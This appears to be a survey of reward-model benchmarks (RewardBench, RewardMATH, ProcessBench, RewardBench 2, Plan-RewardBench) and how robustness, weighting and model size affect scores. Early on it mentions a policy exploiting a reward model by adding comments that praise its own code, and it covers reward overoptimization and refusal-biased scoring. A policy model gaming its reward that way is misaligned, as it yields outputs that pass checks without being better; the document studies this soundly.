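| Lookalike letters | 90 → 59 | 88 → 53 | 92 → 59 |
| Chosen answer before the prompt, to be ignored | 91 → 82 | 92 → 83 | 95 → 81 |
| Maths answer formats swapped | 95 → 73 | 94 → 95 | 97 → 83 |
| "# bad" on both programs | 93 → 93 | 96 → 94 | 99 → 99 |
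| "# bad" on working code, "# good" on buggy code | 93 → 22 | 96 → 56 | 99 → 42 |
| Jailbreak prompt 2 | 91 → 90 | 87 → 32 | 92 → 89 |

Stray spaces and typos had little effect on these three models' accuracy, but paraphrasing lowered it by 8 to 16 points. The worst result in the table is the Skywork 8B model's 22% accuracy when comments labelled the working code bad and the buggy code good. Its accuracy was still 93% when every line of both programs was marked "# bad", so the model gave more weight to the labels than to the code. In RLHF, a policy could exploit this by adding comments that praise its code.

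Some of the other changes are less relevant to everyday use. Few users write prompts in cipher, and lookalike letters turn familiar words into sequences that are rare in a language model's training data, though a person wouldn't notice the difference.

The maths change swaps one of the format differences in RewardBench's own pairs. In every original maths pair, the chosen solution puts its final answer in a LaTeX box and the rejected one puts it under an "# Answer" heading. Wu's team swapped the two formats. A reward model that relied on format alone would have gone from near-perfect to near-zero accuracy. The Skywork 8B model fell from 95% to 73%, so the swap changed which solution it scored higher in at least a fifth of the pairs. InternLM2 20B was unaffected. A gap of a few points between two models on the original maths items could therefore come entirely from differences in how much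 their scores depend on answer format.

Wu and colleagues suggest that high RewardBench scores may partly reflect overfitting, but their experiments give more support to a general weakness in reward models. They trained an ordinary reward model on HelpSteer2, a dataset of rated conversations, without aiming for a high leaderboard score. It still lost 9 to 21 points across RewardBench's four main sections when they altered the text. On paraphrases alone, it lost about 9 points when its section results are weighted by number of items, while most of the leaderboard models lost between 8 and 16. Some overfitting to RewardBench's exact wording could contribute to this difference, but the leaderboard models also started from higher scores, so they had more points to lose. New items written to the same plan as RewardBench would test overfitting more directly.

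The changes also affected rankings. The classifier with the highest accuracy on the original text lost first place after 18 of the 28 changes.

### Training on paraphrases

The proposed remedy is to train a reward model to give an answer and its paraphrase similar scores. For a prompt x, an answer y, a human rating s and a paraphrase y′, the loss is

loss = (r(x, y) − s)² + α · (r(x, y) − r(x, y′))²

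The first term moves the score toward the human rating, and the second penalizes any difference between the scores of the two wordings. Wu's team set α to 10 and used Llama 3 70B to write the paraphrases. They call a model trained this way a regularized reward model. The table compares its accuracy with that of the ordinary model, averaged over the changes that apply to each section.

| Section | Original text, ordinary → regularized | Altered text, ordinary → regularized | Drop, ordinary → regularized |
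|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6 → 90.5 | 78.3 → 82.6 | 15.3 → 7.9 |
| Chat Hard | 70.6 → 66.4 | 54.1 → 57.7 | 16.6 → 8.7 |
| Safety | 84.6 → 78.9 | 75.3 → 73.1 | 9.2 → 5.8 |
| Reasoning | 86.6 → 84.9 | 65.9 → 69.1 | 20.7 → 15.8 |

The paper highlights that the drop on Chat Hard roughly halved. More than half of that improvement comes from a 4.2-point fall in accuracy on the original text; accuracy on the altered text rose by 3.6 points. On Safety, the regularized model did worse on both versions, and the drop shrank only because the score on the original text fell more. The clearest benefit is a gain of three to four points on altered text in the other three sections. The training used only paraphrases of answers, so it is encouraging that the gain extends to code and maths, where the test includes no paraphrases. Adding the paraphrases as extra training examples, with the same ratings as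 the originals, helped less. The paper doesn't report the spread across repeated training runs, so it is hard to say how much of a three-point gain would recur.

The team also used the reward models for best-of-N sampling from 64 answers and for further training on the selected answers. Outputs produced with the regularized reward model beat those produced with the ordinary one in up to 59% of comparisons. The judge was Llama 3 70B, which had also written the training paraphrases, and this may have helped the regularized model. When the team kept only pairs of nearly equal length, the win rates in three settings were 58%, 57% and 52%. Each rate comes from 100 to 250 comparisons, too few to distinguish 52% from a tie.

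### RewardMATH: one right solution and nine wrong ones

*Evaluating Robustness of Reward Models for Mathematical Reasoning* (Kim, Kang and colleagues, 2024) gives a likely reason for the small OpenAssistant model's suspiciously high score of 95.1% on RewardBench's maths pairs. People wrote the correct solutions, often skipping steps they could do in their heads, while a language model wrote the wrong ones. In a later paper, the same group measured an average of 219 tokens for human solutions and 407 for machine-written ones. A reward model can therefore do well on these pairs by favouring short solutions, whereas favouring longer answers helps in much of RewardBench's Chat section. Each problem also has only one wrong solution, so the test shows only how a reward model handles that particular mistake.

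RewardMATH has 483 problems. According to *AceMath* (2024), each has one correct solution, which GPT-4 rewrote from a human one, and nine incorrect solutions produced by various models. A reward model gets a problem right only if it scores the correct solution above all nine others, so random scoring gets 10%. A second metric, mean reciprocal rank, gives partial credit, with 1 for ranking the correct solution first, one half for second, one third for third, and so on.

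Most reward models scored around 30% or lower on RewardMATH, compared with over 95% for the best on RewardBench's maths pairs. Much of that fall is due to RewardMATH's stricter format, in which a model must score the right solution above all nine wrong ones. A reward model that won each comparison 90% of the time would win all nine only 39% of the time if the comparisons were independent. Most generative judges outside the GPT-4 family scored close to zero when they rated solutions one at a time, because they gave right and wrong solutions the same rating.

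The change in the models' order is more revealing than the fall in their scores. The project page for *Evaluating Robustness of Reward Models for Mathematical Reasoning* reports that the small OpenAssistant model dropped below Beaver-7B, which had come last on RewardBench's maths pairs. OpenAssistant released its model before RewardBench existed, so it can't have been tuned to the test. Its 95.1% on the maths pairs came from a flaw in them. InternLM2 7B came first on RewardMATH and also had the best maths score on RM-Bench, at 71.4, although it ranked only tenth on RM-Bench overall. The two benchmarks therefore agree on the best model for maths, despite their different designs.

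RewardMATH scores also appear to track mathematical ability. *Confidence as a Reward* (2025) found a correlation of 0.83 between eight open models' scores on the MATH test and their scores on RewardMATH, although the estimate is imprecise with only eight models.

### Which part of the design matters?

Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization*, built 16 versions of a maths test and checked which one best predicted trouble in use. They had a policy generate 1,024 answers to each problem and applied best-of-N sampling with growing N. As N grows, the reward model's score for the selected answer keeps rising, but the share of correct answers may level off or fall. This is overoptimization, and the team measured it as

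γ = (area between the two curves) / (area under the curve of true accuracy)

A γ of zero means the reward model's scores follow true accuracy perfectly. Measuring γ takes more than 500,000 scorings per reward model, so a test that predicts γ from fewer scorings would be useful. The team computed r² between each test's scores and γ across 14 reward models. An r² of 0 means no straight-line relationship, and 1 means a perfect one.

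| Right solution | Wrong solution | r², MetaMATH-Mistral 7B policy | r², Llama 3 8B policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | One, from GPT-4 without RLHF (RewardBench's design) | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| GPT-4o rewrite | One, from GPT-4 without RLHF | 0.18 | 0.12 |
| Human | One, from a random model | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| GPT-4o rewrite | One, from a random model | 0.82 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o rewrite | Nine, from random models (RewardMATH's design) | 0.94 | 0.80 |
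| GPT-4o, in three styles | GPT-4o, in three styles (RM-Bench's grid) | 0.41 | 0.32 |

Scores from RewardBench's design predict almost nothing. Replacing only the right solution or only the wrong one helps a little, but replacing both raises r² to 0.82 for the first policy, even with one wrong solution per problem. Adding eight more wrong solutions raises it to 0.94. Removing the difference between human and machine writing therefore helps more than adding wrong solutions. RM-Bench's grid predicts less well, probably because its three styles of each wrong answer contain the same mistake.

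This is good evidence against RewardBench's maths pairs, but the case for RewardMATH is narrower than the figure of 0.94 makes it seem. RewardMATH and the measurement of γ both use problems from the same 500-problem set, and RewardMATH's task of choosing the best of ten solutions closely resembles best-of-N sampling. The group that developed RewardMATH also ran the comparison. They found that the designs that best predicted γ were not the best at predicting results from PPO training, and they advise against designing a benchmark solely to maximize the correlation with γ.

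*Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) paired each correct RewardMATH solution with one chosen at random from the nine wrong ones, so random guessing would score 50%. Judges with access to external tools beat ordinary judges by a wider margin than on RewardBench's maths pairs. The ordinary judges' scores are averages over five seeds, but the tool-using judges had only one run, so part of the gap could be noise.

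### ProcessBench: finding the first wrong step

A reward model can choose the correct solution without having found the mistake in the other one. ProcessBench tests whether a model can find the mistake. The model is given one solution at a time and must identify the first wrong step or report that there is none, so it can't succeed by choosing the shorter or tidier of two solutions. The benchmark is mainly for process reward models, which score each step of a solution instead of the whole answer. Its problems come from four maths datasets, which *GPRM* (2026) lists as GSM8K, MATH, OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH.

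*Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) sets out the scoring. One accuracy covers solutions that contain an error, where the model must name the exact step, and another covers fully correct solutions. The main score, F1, is their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 · A(error) · A(correct) / (A(error) + A(correct))

A model that scores 60% on flawed solutions and 90% on correct ones gets an F1 of 72%, slightly below the ordinary average of 75%. A model that calls every solution correct scores 0% on the flawed ones, so its F1 is zero however many correct solutions the test contains.

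Many process reward models output a score for each step, so evaluators have to choose a threshold below which a step counts as an error. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) describes choosing the threshold that gives the highest F1 on ProcessBench's MATH subset. This tunes the model to part of the test, which can favour it slightly over a model with a threshold fixed in advance. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) uses a fixed threshold of 0.5 for its new method.

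That paper, from September 2026, reports a 9.2% improvement over a standard process reward model trained in the same setup. The new method also beat Qwen2.5-Math-PRM, an established process reward model, by 4.2% on the MATH subset, but Qwen2.5-Math-PRM had the best overall result. The paper attributes this to Qwen2.5-Math-PRM having many more step-by-step labels. A model trained on automatically generated step labels had a very low F1.

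## RewardBench 2: new prompts and one right answer among four

RewardBench took most of its prompts from existing public tests, and a reward model could get many of its maths items right from format alone. Ai2 no longer updates that leaderboard, and warns in its notes on Hugging Face that many of the top models had been trained on contaminated data. RewardBench 2, which Ai2 released in 2025, uses mostly new prompts. In five of its six domains, the reward model has to pick the one right answer among four.

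### Where the prompts and answers come from

About 70% of the 1,865 prompts are previously unreleased questions that people typed to a chatbot, collected with their consent by the WildChat project. Malik and colleagues started with about 3,000 prompts and discarded more than a third during manual checks and filtering. They also checked the prompts for overlap with twenty tests that developers commonly use on language models. This protection weakens with time, because the prompts and answers are now public and may end up in the training data of later models.

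| Domain | Items | Right answer | Wrong answers | How the team checked the labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | Accurate | Contain factual errors | GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had to agree |
| Precise Instruction Following | 160 | Obeys an added rule | Break the rule | A program tested each answer, then people checked |
| Maths | 183 | Correct solution | Incorrect solutions | Majority vote, then people checked every item |
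| Safety | 450 | Declines, fully or in part | Comply | GPT-4o applied written criteria, then people checked every item |
| Focus | 495 | Answers the prompt | Answer altered versions of the prompt | People checked the method but not every item |
| Ties | 102 | Several correct answers | Several incorrect answers | People checked by hand |

The labels are least certain in Factuality. Some of its answers were generated normally, and others came from models told to include subtle errors. GPT-4o labelled each answer accurate or inaccurate. Claude 3.7 Sonnet then picked the most accurate of the four answers in each item, and the team discarded the roughly 30% of items where the two models disagreed. People only spot-checked the rest, so items on which both models made the same mistake could remain in the benchmark. In trials, reward models had more trouble with unprompted errors than with requested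 ones. The final set includes both kinds because unprompted errors alone would have given too few items.

For maths, several models each wrote five solutions to a problem, and the most common final answer became the reference. Llama 3.1 8B then marked the solutions against it. Neither step is reliable, so people verified all 183 items. In one item, the task is to classify a triangle with angles of 27°, 73° and 80°. The correct answer is acute and scalene, but the answer in all three wrong solutions is obtuse. Language models wrote all the solutions, right and wrong, so a reward model can no longer pick the right one just by telling human writing from machine writing, as it could on RewardBench.

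Each Precise Instruction Following prompt has an extra rule, such as putting an emoji at the end of every sentence. All four answers to a prompt come from the same model. Otherwise, a reward model might have to choose between a good answer that broke the rule and a poor one that obeyed it, and it isn't clear which should score higher.

Focus builds on the LLMBar items in RewardBench's Chat Hard section. A language model altered each prompt slightly, and the answers to the altered prompts became wrong answers to the original. One original prompt is about the reasons for and against using the atomic bomb in 1945, and its wrong answers are about the bomb's effects on international relations, the environment and American public opinion.

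The Safety prompts come from CoCoNot, an existing dataset about when a chatbot should not simply comply. Malik's team left out categories where people disagree about how a chatbot should respond. Each item has one answer that declines and three that comply, so a reward model that always preferred refusals would score very well. The 250 harmless prompts in RewardBench that only sound dangerous would have exposed that bias. A high Safety score on the new test is therefore little evidence about whether a policy trained with the reward model would refuse ordinary requests.

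### How Ties works

The prompts in Ties have many correct answers. "Name a color of the rainbow" has seven, and a good reward model should score all of them above every wrong answer without strongly preferring any one. Part of the Ties score is accuracy, which requires every correct answer to score higher than every incorrect one. The other part depends on whether the gap between correct and incorrect answers is larger than the gap between the highest- and lowest-scored correct answers.

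The invented scores below illustrate this with three correct colours and one incorrect one, brown. The gap to the wrong answer is the lowest correct score minus the score for brown.

| Reward model | Red | Green | Indigo | Brown (wrong) | Gap to wrong answer | Spread of right answers | Order correct? | Gap larger than spread? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5.0 | 4.8 | 4.6 | 2.1 | 2.5 | 0.4 | yes | yes |
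| B | 5.0 | 4.1 | 2.4 | 2.1 | 0.3 | 2.6 | yes | no |
| C | 5.0 | 4.8 | 2.0 | 2.1 | −0.1 | 3.0 | no | no |

If the two parts counted equally, A would get full marks, B half and C none. B scores the rainbow colours above the wrong answers, but in RLHF it would reward a policy more for switching from indigo to red than from brown to indigo, so the policy would probably learn to say "red" every time.

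The gap requirement is the stricter of the two, because a reward model that ranks any wrong answer above a right one has a negative gap, which can't exceed the spread. Doubling all the scores, or adding 100 to them, changes neither result, so Ties can use gap sizes without favouring reward models whose scores cover a wide range.

### Six domains with equal weight

The final score is the plain average of the six domain scores:

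score = (Factuality + Precise Instruction Following + Maths + Safety + Focus + Ties) / 6

Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, a classifier, has the highest score in Malik and colleagues' results, averaging 84.1 across the six subsets. The table shows it with five other models from their list of the top 21.

| Model | Design | Factuality | Precise IF | Maths | Safety | Focus | Ties | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
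| Skywork-Reward-V2, Llama 3.1 8B | classifier | 84.6 | 66.3 | 77.6 | 96.7 | 98.4 | 81.2 | 84.1 |
| LMUnit, Qwen 2.5 72B | judge | 87.2 | 54.4 | 72.7 | 91.3 | 96.8 | 90.1 | 82.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | judge | 75.5 | 61.9 | 89.8 | 88.1 | 80.5 | 81.1 | 79.5 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, Qwen3 8B | classifier | 79.9 | 50.0 | 77.0 | 94.0 | 96.4 | 72.9 | 78.4 |
| Claude Opus 4 | judge | 82.7 | 41.9 | 74.9 | 89.5 | 86.2 | 83.7 | 76.5 |
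| INF-ORM, Llama 3.1 70B | classifier | 74.1 | 41.9 | 69.9 | 96.4 | 90.3 | 86.2 | 76.5 |

Scores average about 20 points lower on RewardBench 2 than on RewardBench, but the two benchmarks rank models similarly. Across 17 reward models that Malik's team trained, the scores had a correlation of 0.97. Three of those models were deliberately made bad by training them on data with the preferences reversed, and such extreme cases raise a correlation. Without those three, the correlation calculated from the published scores is about 0.90.

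Because the domains are weighted equally, the overall ranking depends heavily on those with the fewest questions. Changing the final score by one point takes about 30 Focus items but only about 10 Precise Instruction Following items. Ties, Precise Instruction Following and Maths together contain 445 items, less than a quarter of the test, but make up half of the score. The 21 top models also differ most in these three domains, with scores spanning 31 points on Precise Instruction Following, 28 on Maths and 23 on Ties, compared with 9 on Safety.

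The weighting can also change which of two models scores higher. Gemini 2.5 Pro leads the Skywork model built on Qwen3 8B by 1.1 points. If every item counted equally, the Skywork model would lead by 4 points, 84.4 to 80.4. Dropping Ties instead would put it ahead by 0.3 points. The models' answers are the same in all these calculations, and there is no strong reason to think equal domain weights match a particular user's needs.

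### A classifier and a judge compared

Gemini 2.5 Pro beats the leading Skywork classifier by 12 points on Maths and trails it by 18 on Focus. The Maths lead makes sense because a strong general model can work through a problem before deciding, whereas the classifier must score the answer straight away. The Focus result is more surprising, because spotting an off-topic answer seems much easier than checking a calculation. Not all judges share this weakness, since Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 92.1 on Focus and LMUnit scored 96.8.

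Training data may account for much of the classifier's lead. Malik's team trained reward models from the same Tulu 3 8B model on two preference datasets and reported the best result for each. The Skywork dataset, an earlier and much smaller collection from the classifier's developers, gave 93.7 on Focus, compared with 71.3 for Ai2's own Tulu dataset. On Factuality, Tulu led with 74.3 to Skywork's 62.9. The averages were much closer, at 66.7 for Skywork and 63.5 for Tulu. Training on both datasets gave an average of 68.2, with 73.3 on Factuality and 88.9 on Focus.

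Models with the same average can also differ widely on individual subsets. INF-ORM and Claude Opus 4 both score 76.5, but Claude is almost 9 points better on Factuality and 7 points worse on Safety. Someone who wants a reward model to catch made-up facts therefore has good reason to prefer Claude.

### Two ways to score a generative judge

Malik and colleagues tried two methods of scoring generative judges. In the ranking method, the judge receives all four answers at once and picks the best. In the rating method, it receives one answer at a time and rates it from 1 to 10. Ranking lets the judge compare answers directly, while rating resembles a classifier and produces the separate scores required for RLHF.

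Partial credit for tied ratings equals what the judge would score on average by breaking the ties at random, so it doesn't favour judges over classifiers. It is also uncommon, appearing in only about 2% of entries in a Stanford lab's collection of item-level RewardBench 2 results for 188 models, although the figure would presumably be higher for judges alone.

Reporting the better of the two methods does favour judges slightly. Suppose a judge is equally good under both, with a true score of 78, and each measured score has a standard error of one point, meaning that it typically misses the true value by about that much. The higher of the two measurements will tend to be too high. If the errors follow a bell curve, the average excess is

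σ · √((1 − ρ) / π)

where σ is the standard error and ρ is the correlation between the two errors. The excess is 0.56 points if the errors are independent and 0.40 if the correlation is 0.5, which may be closer to the truth because both methods use the same questions. Classifiers get only one attempt. A bonus of half a point is too small to explain Gemini's position in the table, but it is as large as many of the gaps between neighbours on the leaderboard.

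When a judge's scores really differ between the two methods, the published figure can also mislead developers. If a judge scored 78 when ranking and 72 when rating, the leaderboard would show 78, but a developer who needed separate ratings for RLHF would be using the method that scored 72. According to its documentation on Ecosyste.ms, the official code uses ranking unless the user asks for ratings. It always uses ratings for Ties, where a prompt can have more than 20 answers. A judge's default score therefore combines five domains of ranking with one of rating.

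### Reward models lean towards their own base model

Researchers had found that language models acting as judges favour their own writing. Malik and colleagues looked for the same bias in classifier reward models, which inherit most of their weights from a base model that can itself write answers. They collected answers to 977 prompts from eight models, scored them with reward models built on Tulu, Llama and Qwen, and calculated how the answers from each of the eight ranked on average.

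A reward model may rank one model's answers highly simply because they are better. The team therefore compared how different reward models ranked the same answers. If Qwen-based reward models ranked Qwen's answers second on average and Llama-based ones ranked them third, the difference would show a bias towards Qwen in the Qwen-based models, whatever rank the answers deserved.

Each group of reward models ranked answers from its own base model, or from a close relative, higher than the other groups did. The effect was small but remained when the team separated the reward models by training data. The training data also mattered, as reward models trained on Tulu preferences favoured Tulu's answers more than those trained on Skywork preferences did.

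This preference could raise a reward model's benchmark score when its base model wrote the right answer and lower it when its base model wrote a wrong one. RewardBench 2 therefore draws its answers from 20 models, including Llama, Qwen, Mistral, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so that no single family supplies most of the right answers. In Precise Instruction Following, the same model wrote all four answers to each prompt, so a preference for that model can't affect the choice.

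Mixing sources reduces the problem but may not eliminate it. Three of the eight models that wrote the maths solutions belong to the Qwen family, and two of those specialize in mathematics. If the Qwen models supplied more than their share of the correct solutions, a Qwen-based reward model would score slightly higher by recognizing their style. Malik's team found that Qwen-based reward models were unusually good at maths for their size. They attribute this to Qwen's own mathematical ability, which is probably the main reason, but recognizing Qwen's style could also contribute.

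### Scores reported by late 2026

The best classifier result is still 84.1, from the model that led the original results. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) describes training on 26 million preference pairs that people and language models selected together from a pool of 40 million. The first Skywork models were trained on about 82,000 pairs.

Higher scores have come from judges with elaborate instructions. *Open Rubric System* (2026) reports 90.7, apparently the highest published score, using Alibaba's Qwen3 235B model without further training. For each pair of answers, the judge lists the important differences, writes criteria suited to that pair, and scores the comparison on each criterion from −2 to 2. A separate step computes the weighted average. The judge compares every pair in both orders, and conflicting verdicts count as a tie. The developers used an automated search to improve the judge's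 general guidelines for writing criteria, testing each version on about 2,000 human-labelled pairs from outside the benchmarks. The same judge scored 85.4 with the original guidelines, so better guidelines alone added 5.3 points. Since the system compares two answers at a time, its 90.7 is comparable with Skywork's 84.1 only if the right answer had to beat all three wrong ones.

*Skill-RM* (2026) allows a cleaner comparison because it tests several methods with the same judge, Qwen3.5 27B. The Skill-RM method gives the judge a written procedure and a library of criteria and tools to consult as needed.

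| Method, all using Qwen3.5 27B | RewardBench 2 score |
|---|---|
| Library pasted into the prompt | 77.7 |
| Plain judging prompt | 81.1 |
| Plain prompt with a Python tool | 82.7 |
| Open Rubric System | 84.0 |
| Skill-RM | 85.0 |
| Skill-RM with extra material for individual items | 86.0 |

The same model's score varies by more than 8 points depending on how it judges. The Skywork classifier's score of 84.1 differs from those of the two best judging methods by only one or two points, and the top result depends on extra material from the Open Rubric System for individual items. A judge's score is therefore hard to interpret without its instructions, and two papers that name the same judge may describe quite different systems.

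Some recent papers also use only part of the benchmark under the same name, so their scores shouldn't be ranked with the official ones. *RM-OPD* (2026) averages just Safety and Maths, and its best 7B judge scores 74.7. On those two domains, Gemini 2.5 Pro would average 89.0 and the top Skywork classifier 87.2, the reverse of their order on the full test. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) drops Ties and sets aside 100 items from each remaining domain to develop its judging instructions. Keeping those items out of the final test is good practice, but it leaves only 60 items for Precise Instruction Following and 83 for Maths. The paper averages three runs, which reduces noise from the judge's random sampling but not from having so few questions.

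### Agents and personal preferences

RewardBench 2 covers single replies to single prompts. Language models now often work as agents, which take many steps and use tools such as search engines or databases. *Aligning Agents via Planning* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) introduces Plan-RewardBench, where a reward model compares two complete records of an agent's work, including its messages, tool calls and what the tools returned. The four groups of tasks cover refusing unsafe requests, recognizing that the available tools can't help, planning with several constraints, and recovering from errors.

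Most of the records come from agents' ordinary attempts, and the team made others by inserting mistakes into good ones. A poor record may read smoothly while its final answer contradicts what a tool returned, so a reward model that reads only the answer would miss the problem. Three language models scored each record, and two people who independently judged a sample of 291 pairs agreed well beyond chance. Every type of reward model that Wang and colleagues tested did much worse on long records.

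Even a complete record may not show whether an agent finished its task. You et al. point out that a judge may need to open a file or query a database to find out, and a benchmark of fixed texts can't test that. *DeepResearch RewardBench* (2026) extends the one-right-answer format to long research reports and adds a harder task in which a reward model must rank a whole set of reports correctly.

RewardBench 2 treats a right answer as right for everyone. But one user may want a short reply and another a detailed one, so a test of personal preferences would need labels that record who is asking.

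## The same recipe at several model sizes

In Malik and colleagues' RewardBench 2 results, the leading classifier has 8 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) and scores 7.6 points higher than INF-ORM, which has 70 billion. Different teams trained the two models on different data, and the effect of the data may outweigh the effect of size, so the result doesn't mean that smaller reward models are better.

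A leaderboard also contains fewer independent comparisons than its length suggests. Ahrabian, Jandaghi and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling*, found that at least half of the top 30 entries on RewardBench in December 2024 started from Llama 3 models. According to *Skywork-Reward-V2*, 16 of the top 20 shared a base model or had very similar training data. The effect of size is easier to see in model families that share a recipe, meaning the same data and training method at every size.

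### Tülu 2 and Qwen1.5 on RewardBench

Lambert and colleagues compared two such families of chat models, using the scores implied by their DPO training.

| Model | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning | Prior Sets | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 2 7B | 97.5 | 56.1 | 73.3 | 71.8 | 47.7 | 71.7 |
| Tülu 2 13B | 95.8 | 58.3 | 78.2 | 73.2 | 49.5 | 73.4 |
| Tülu 2 70B | 97.5 | 60.5 | 83.9 | 74.1 | 52.8 | 76.1 |
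| Qwen1.5 7B | 53.6 | 69.1 | 74.8 | 90.4 | 42.9 | 68.7 |
| Qwen1.5 14B | 57.3 | 70.2 | 76.3 | 89.6 | 41.2 | 69.8 |
| Qwen1.5 72B | 62.3 | 66.0 | 72.0 | 85.5 | 42.3 | 68.2 |

Tülu 2 improves with each increase in size, gaining 4.4 points overall for a tenfold increase. More than half of that gain comes from Safety, while Reasoning adds little. Chat is already close to its maximum at 7B, and its drop at 13B amounts to six of the 358 items.

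The Qwen1.5 scores barely change overall because a gain of 8.7 points on Chat roughly cancels losses elsewhere, including 4.9 points on Reasoning. Lambert and colleagues suggest that the test pairs were too unlike the models' training data. That seems plausible, since the Qwen models score not far above chance on Chat, where most reward models score highest. Their ranking on Safety is also uncertain, because the error in the published weights inflates the 14B model's score by about five points. The Qwen series is therefore weak evidence that size doesn't help.

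### From 8B to 70B on RewardBench 2

Malik and colleagues trained 8B and 70B classifiers on the same preference data. They started from Llama 3.1 Instruct, Meta's chat model, and from Tulu 3 SFT, which Ai2 made by fine-tuning Llama 3.1 on example answers. Each cell gives the 8B score followed by the 70B score.

| Domain | Tulu 3 SFT, Tulu and Skywork data | Llama 3.1 Instruct, Tulu and Skywork data | Tulu 3 SFT, Tulu data only |
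|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 73.3 → 80.8 | 74.3 → 81.3 | 74.3 → 79.6 |
| Precise Instruction Following | 38.8 → 36.9 | 44.4 → 41.9 | 35.6 → 32.5 |
| Maths | 57.9 → 67.8 | 61.7 → 69.9 | 62.3 → 65.6 |
| Safety | 89.8 → 86.9 | 89.6 → 88.4 | 81.1 → 83.1 |
| Focus | 88.9 → 77.8 | 90.7 → 86.5 | 71.3 → 63.2 |
| Ties | 60.6 → 83.1 | 76.4 → 88.3 | 56.1 → 73.1 |
| Average | 68.2 → 72.2 | 72.8 → 76.1 | 63.5 → 66.2 |

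A roughly ninefold increase in size adds 2.7 to 4.0 points to the average. Factuality, Maths and Ties improve in all three comparisons, while Precise Instruction Following and Focus get worse. Most of the gain comes from Ties, without which the average would change by +0.3, +1.5 and −0.1 points. A developer who doesn't need a reward model to treat equally good answers alike would gain much less from the 70B models than their averages suggest.

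These figures may understate the benefit of size. The table shows the best model for each combination, and the team tried many more training settings at 8B than at 70B. A 70B model tuned as carefully might have done better, perhaps on Focus too.

A smaller model with a different base can also match the larger ones. A classifier built on Qwen2.5 7B Instruct with the same combined data averages 73.3, ahead of the 70B Tulu model. On the 183 Maths items it scores 71.6, against 67.8 for the 70B Tulu model and 69.9 for the 70B Llama model, both trained on that data. Those leads are seven questions and three questions, and a lead of three questions is no reason to think the 7B model is better at maths than the Llama model.

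### Below 8B

The Skywork-Reward-V2 series extends the comparison down to 0.6B parameters. Its developers trained every model in the table on the same 26 million preference pairs. The last column shows the average score across seven benchmarks, including RewardBench, RewardBench 2 and RM-Bench.

| Base model | RewardBench 2 | Factuality | Maths | Ties | RM-Bench, easy | RM-Bench, hard | Seven benchmarks |
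|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 61.3 | 58.2 | 71.6 | 34.0 | 90.3 | 54.8 | 70.9 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 68.3 | 65.8 | 72.7 | 48.7 | 93.0 | 59.7 | 75.2 |
| Qwen3 4B | 75.5 | 77.3 | 73.2 | 67.4 | 92.1 | 67.9 | 77.8 |
| Qwen3 8B | 78.2 | 79.8 | 77.0 | 72.9 | 91.9 | 70.1 | 79.3 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 64.3 | 60.9 | 59.6 | 43.1 | 91.3 | 57.8 | 72.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 74.7 | 76.2 | 69.4 | 67.7 | 91.5 | 67.8 | 77.1 |
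| Llama 3.1 8B | 84.1 | 84.6 | 77.6 | 81.2 | 97.0 | 86.5 | 85.8 |

Scores on Ties again improve most with size, followed by Factuality. The larger Qwen3 models also depend less on style. Accuracy rises by 15 points on RM-Bench's hard comparisons but hardly changes on the easy ones, where the right answer has the more elaborate style. The Focus score rises from 79.4 at 0.6B to 96.4 at 8B, so the drop in Malik and colleagues' 70B models is not a general effect of size.

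In the Qwen3 series, each doubling in size adds less to the seven-benchmark average: about 2.9 points between 0.6B and 1.7B, 2.1 between 1.7B and 4B, and 1.5 between 4B and 8B. In the Llama series, by contrast, the gain is larger from 3B to 8B than from 1B to 3B. However, its 8B model comes from an earlier Llama release than the other two, so the 3B and 8B models differ in more than size.

Other families show the same large early gains. When Ahrabian and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models to predict human ratings, the RewardBench score rose from 59.0 at 0.5B to 78.6 at 1.5B, 80.8 at 3B and 86.5 at 7B. *CodeScaler* (2026) reports RM-Bench scores for its programming reward models of 78.8 at 1.7B, 82.9 at 4B and 84.1 at 8B. For maths reward models, *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) found large gains on nearly every test from 1.5B to 7B, but it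 found further gains at 72B mainly on the harder tests.

Size also seems to matter for generative judges. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) used judges of 0.6B to 14B to train a 4B policy, then compared the resulting policies rather than the judges' accuracy. Among judges that answer without reasoning first, the 14B judge produced the best policy, so using a judge larger than the model it trains can help. In a fit across 16 combinations of judge and policy, the policy's Elo rating rose by 136 points with each doubling of a non-reasoning judge's size, enough for the better policy to win about 69% of comparisons. The fit describes those 16 results well, but that doesn't show it would predict new ones.

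### WorldPM: some abilities improve with size and others don't

In *WorldPM*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5 models with 1.5B, 7B and 72B parameters on about 15 million pairs of answers from StackExchange, a group of question-and-answer websites. In each pair, the chosen answer was the one with more net votes. They measured the Bradley-Terry loss on other test sets as training progressed.

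Some tests use wrong answers that look good but contain a factual error or miss the question. On these, the loss fell steadily with more data at all three sizes. On questions with checkable answers, the 1.5B model didn't improve on any test. The 7B model improved slightly on basic Python problems and instruction following but got worse on harder coding and science questions, while the 72B model improved on all of them. On tests of what people or GPT-4 preferred, more training didn't help at any size, and the 7B and 72B models did about equally well.

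Part of the reason may be that the larger models were less influenced by length and formatting, which GPT-4 and Chatbot Arena users tend to reward. After the team adjusted for style, the 72B model did better than the 7B model on these tests, except the one labelled by GPT-4, where it was slightly behind. A larger reward model can therefore score lower on a preference test because it ignores style, which it arguably should. The loss also depends on the size of the margins, so overconfidence can increase it even if the model ranks answers just as well.

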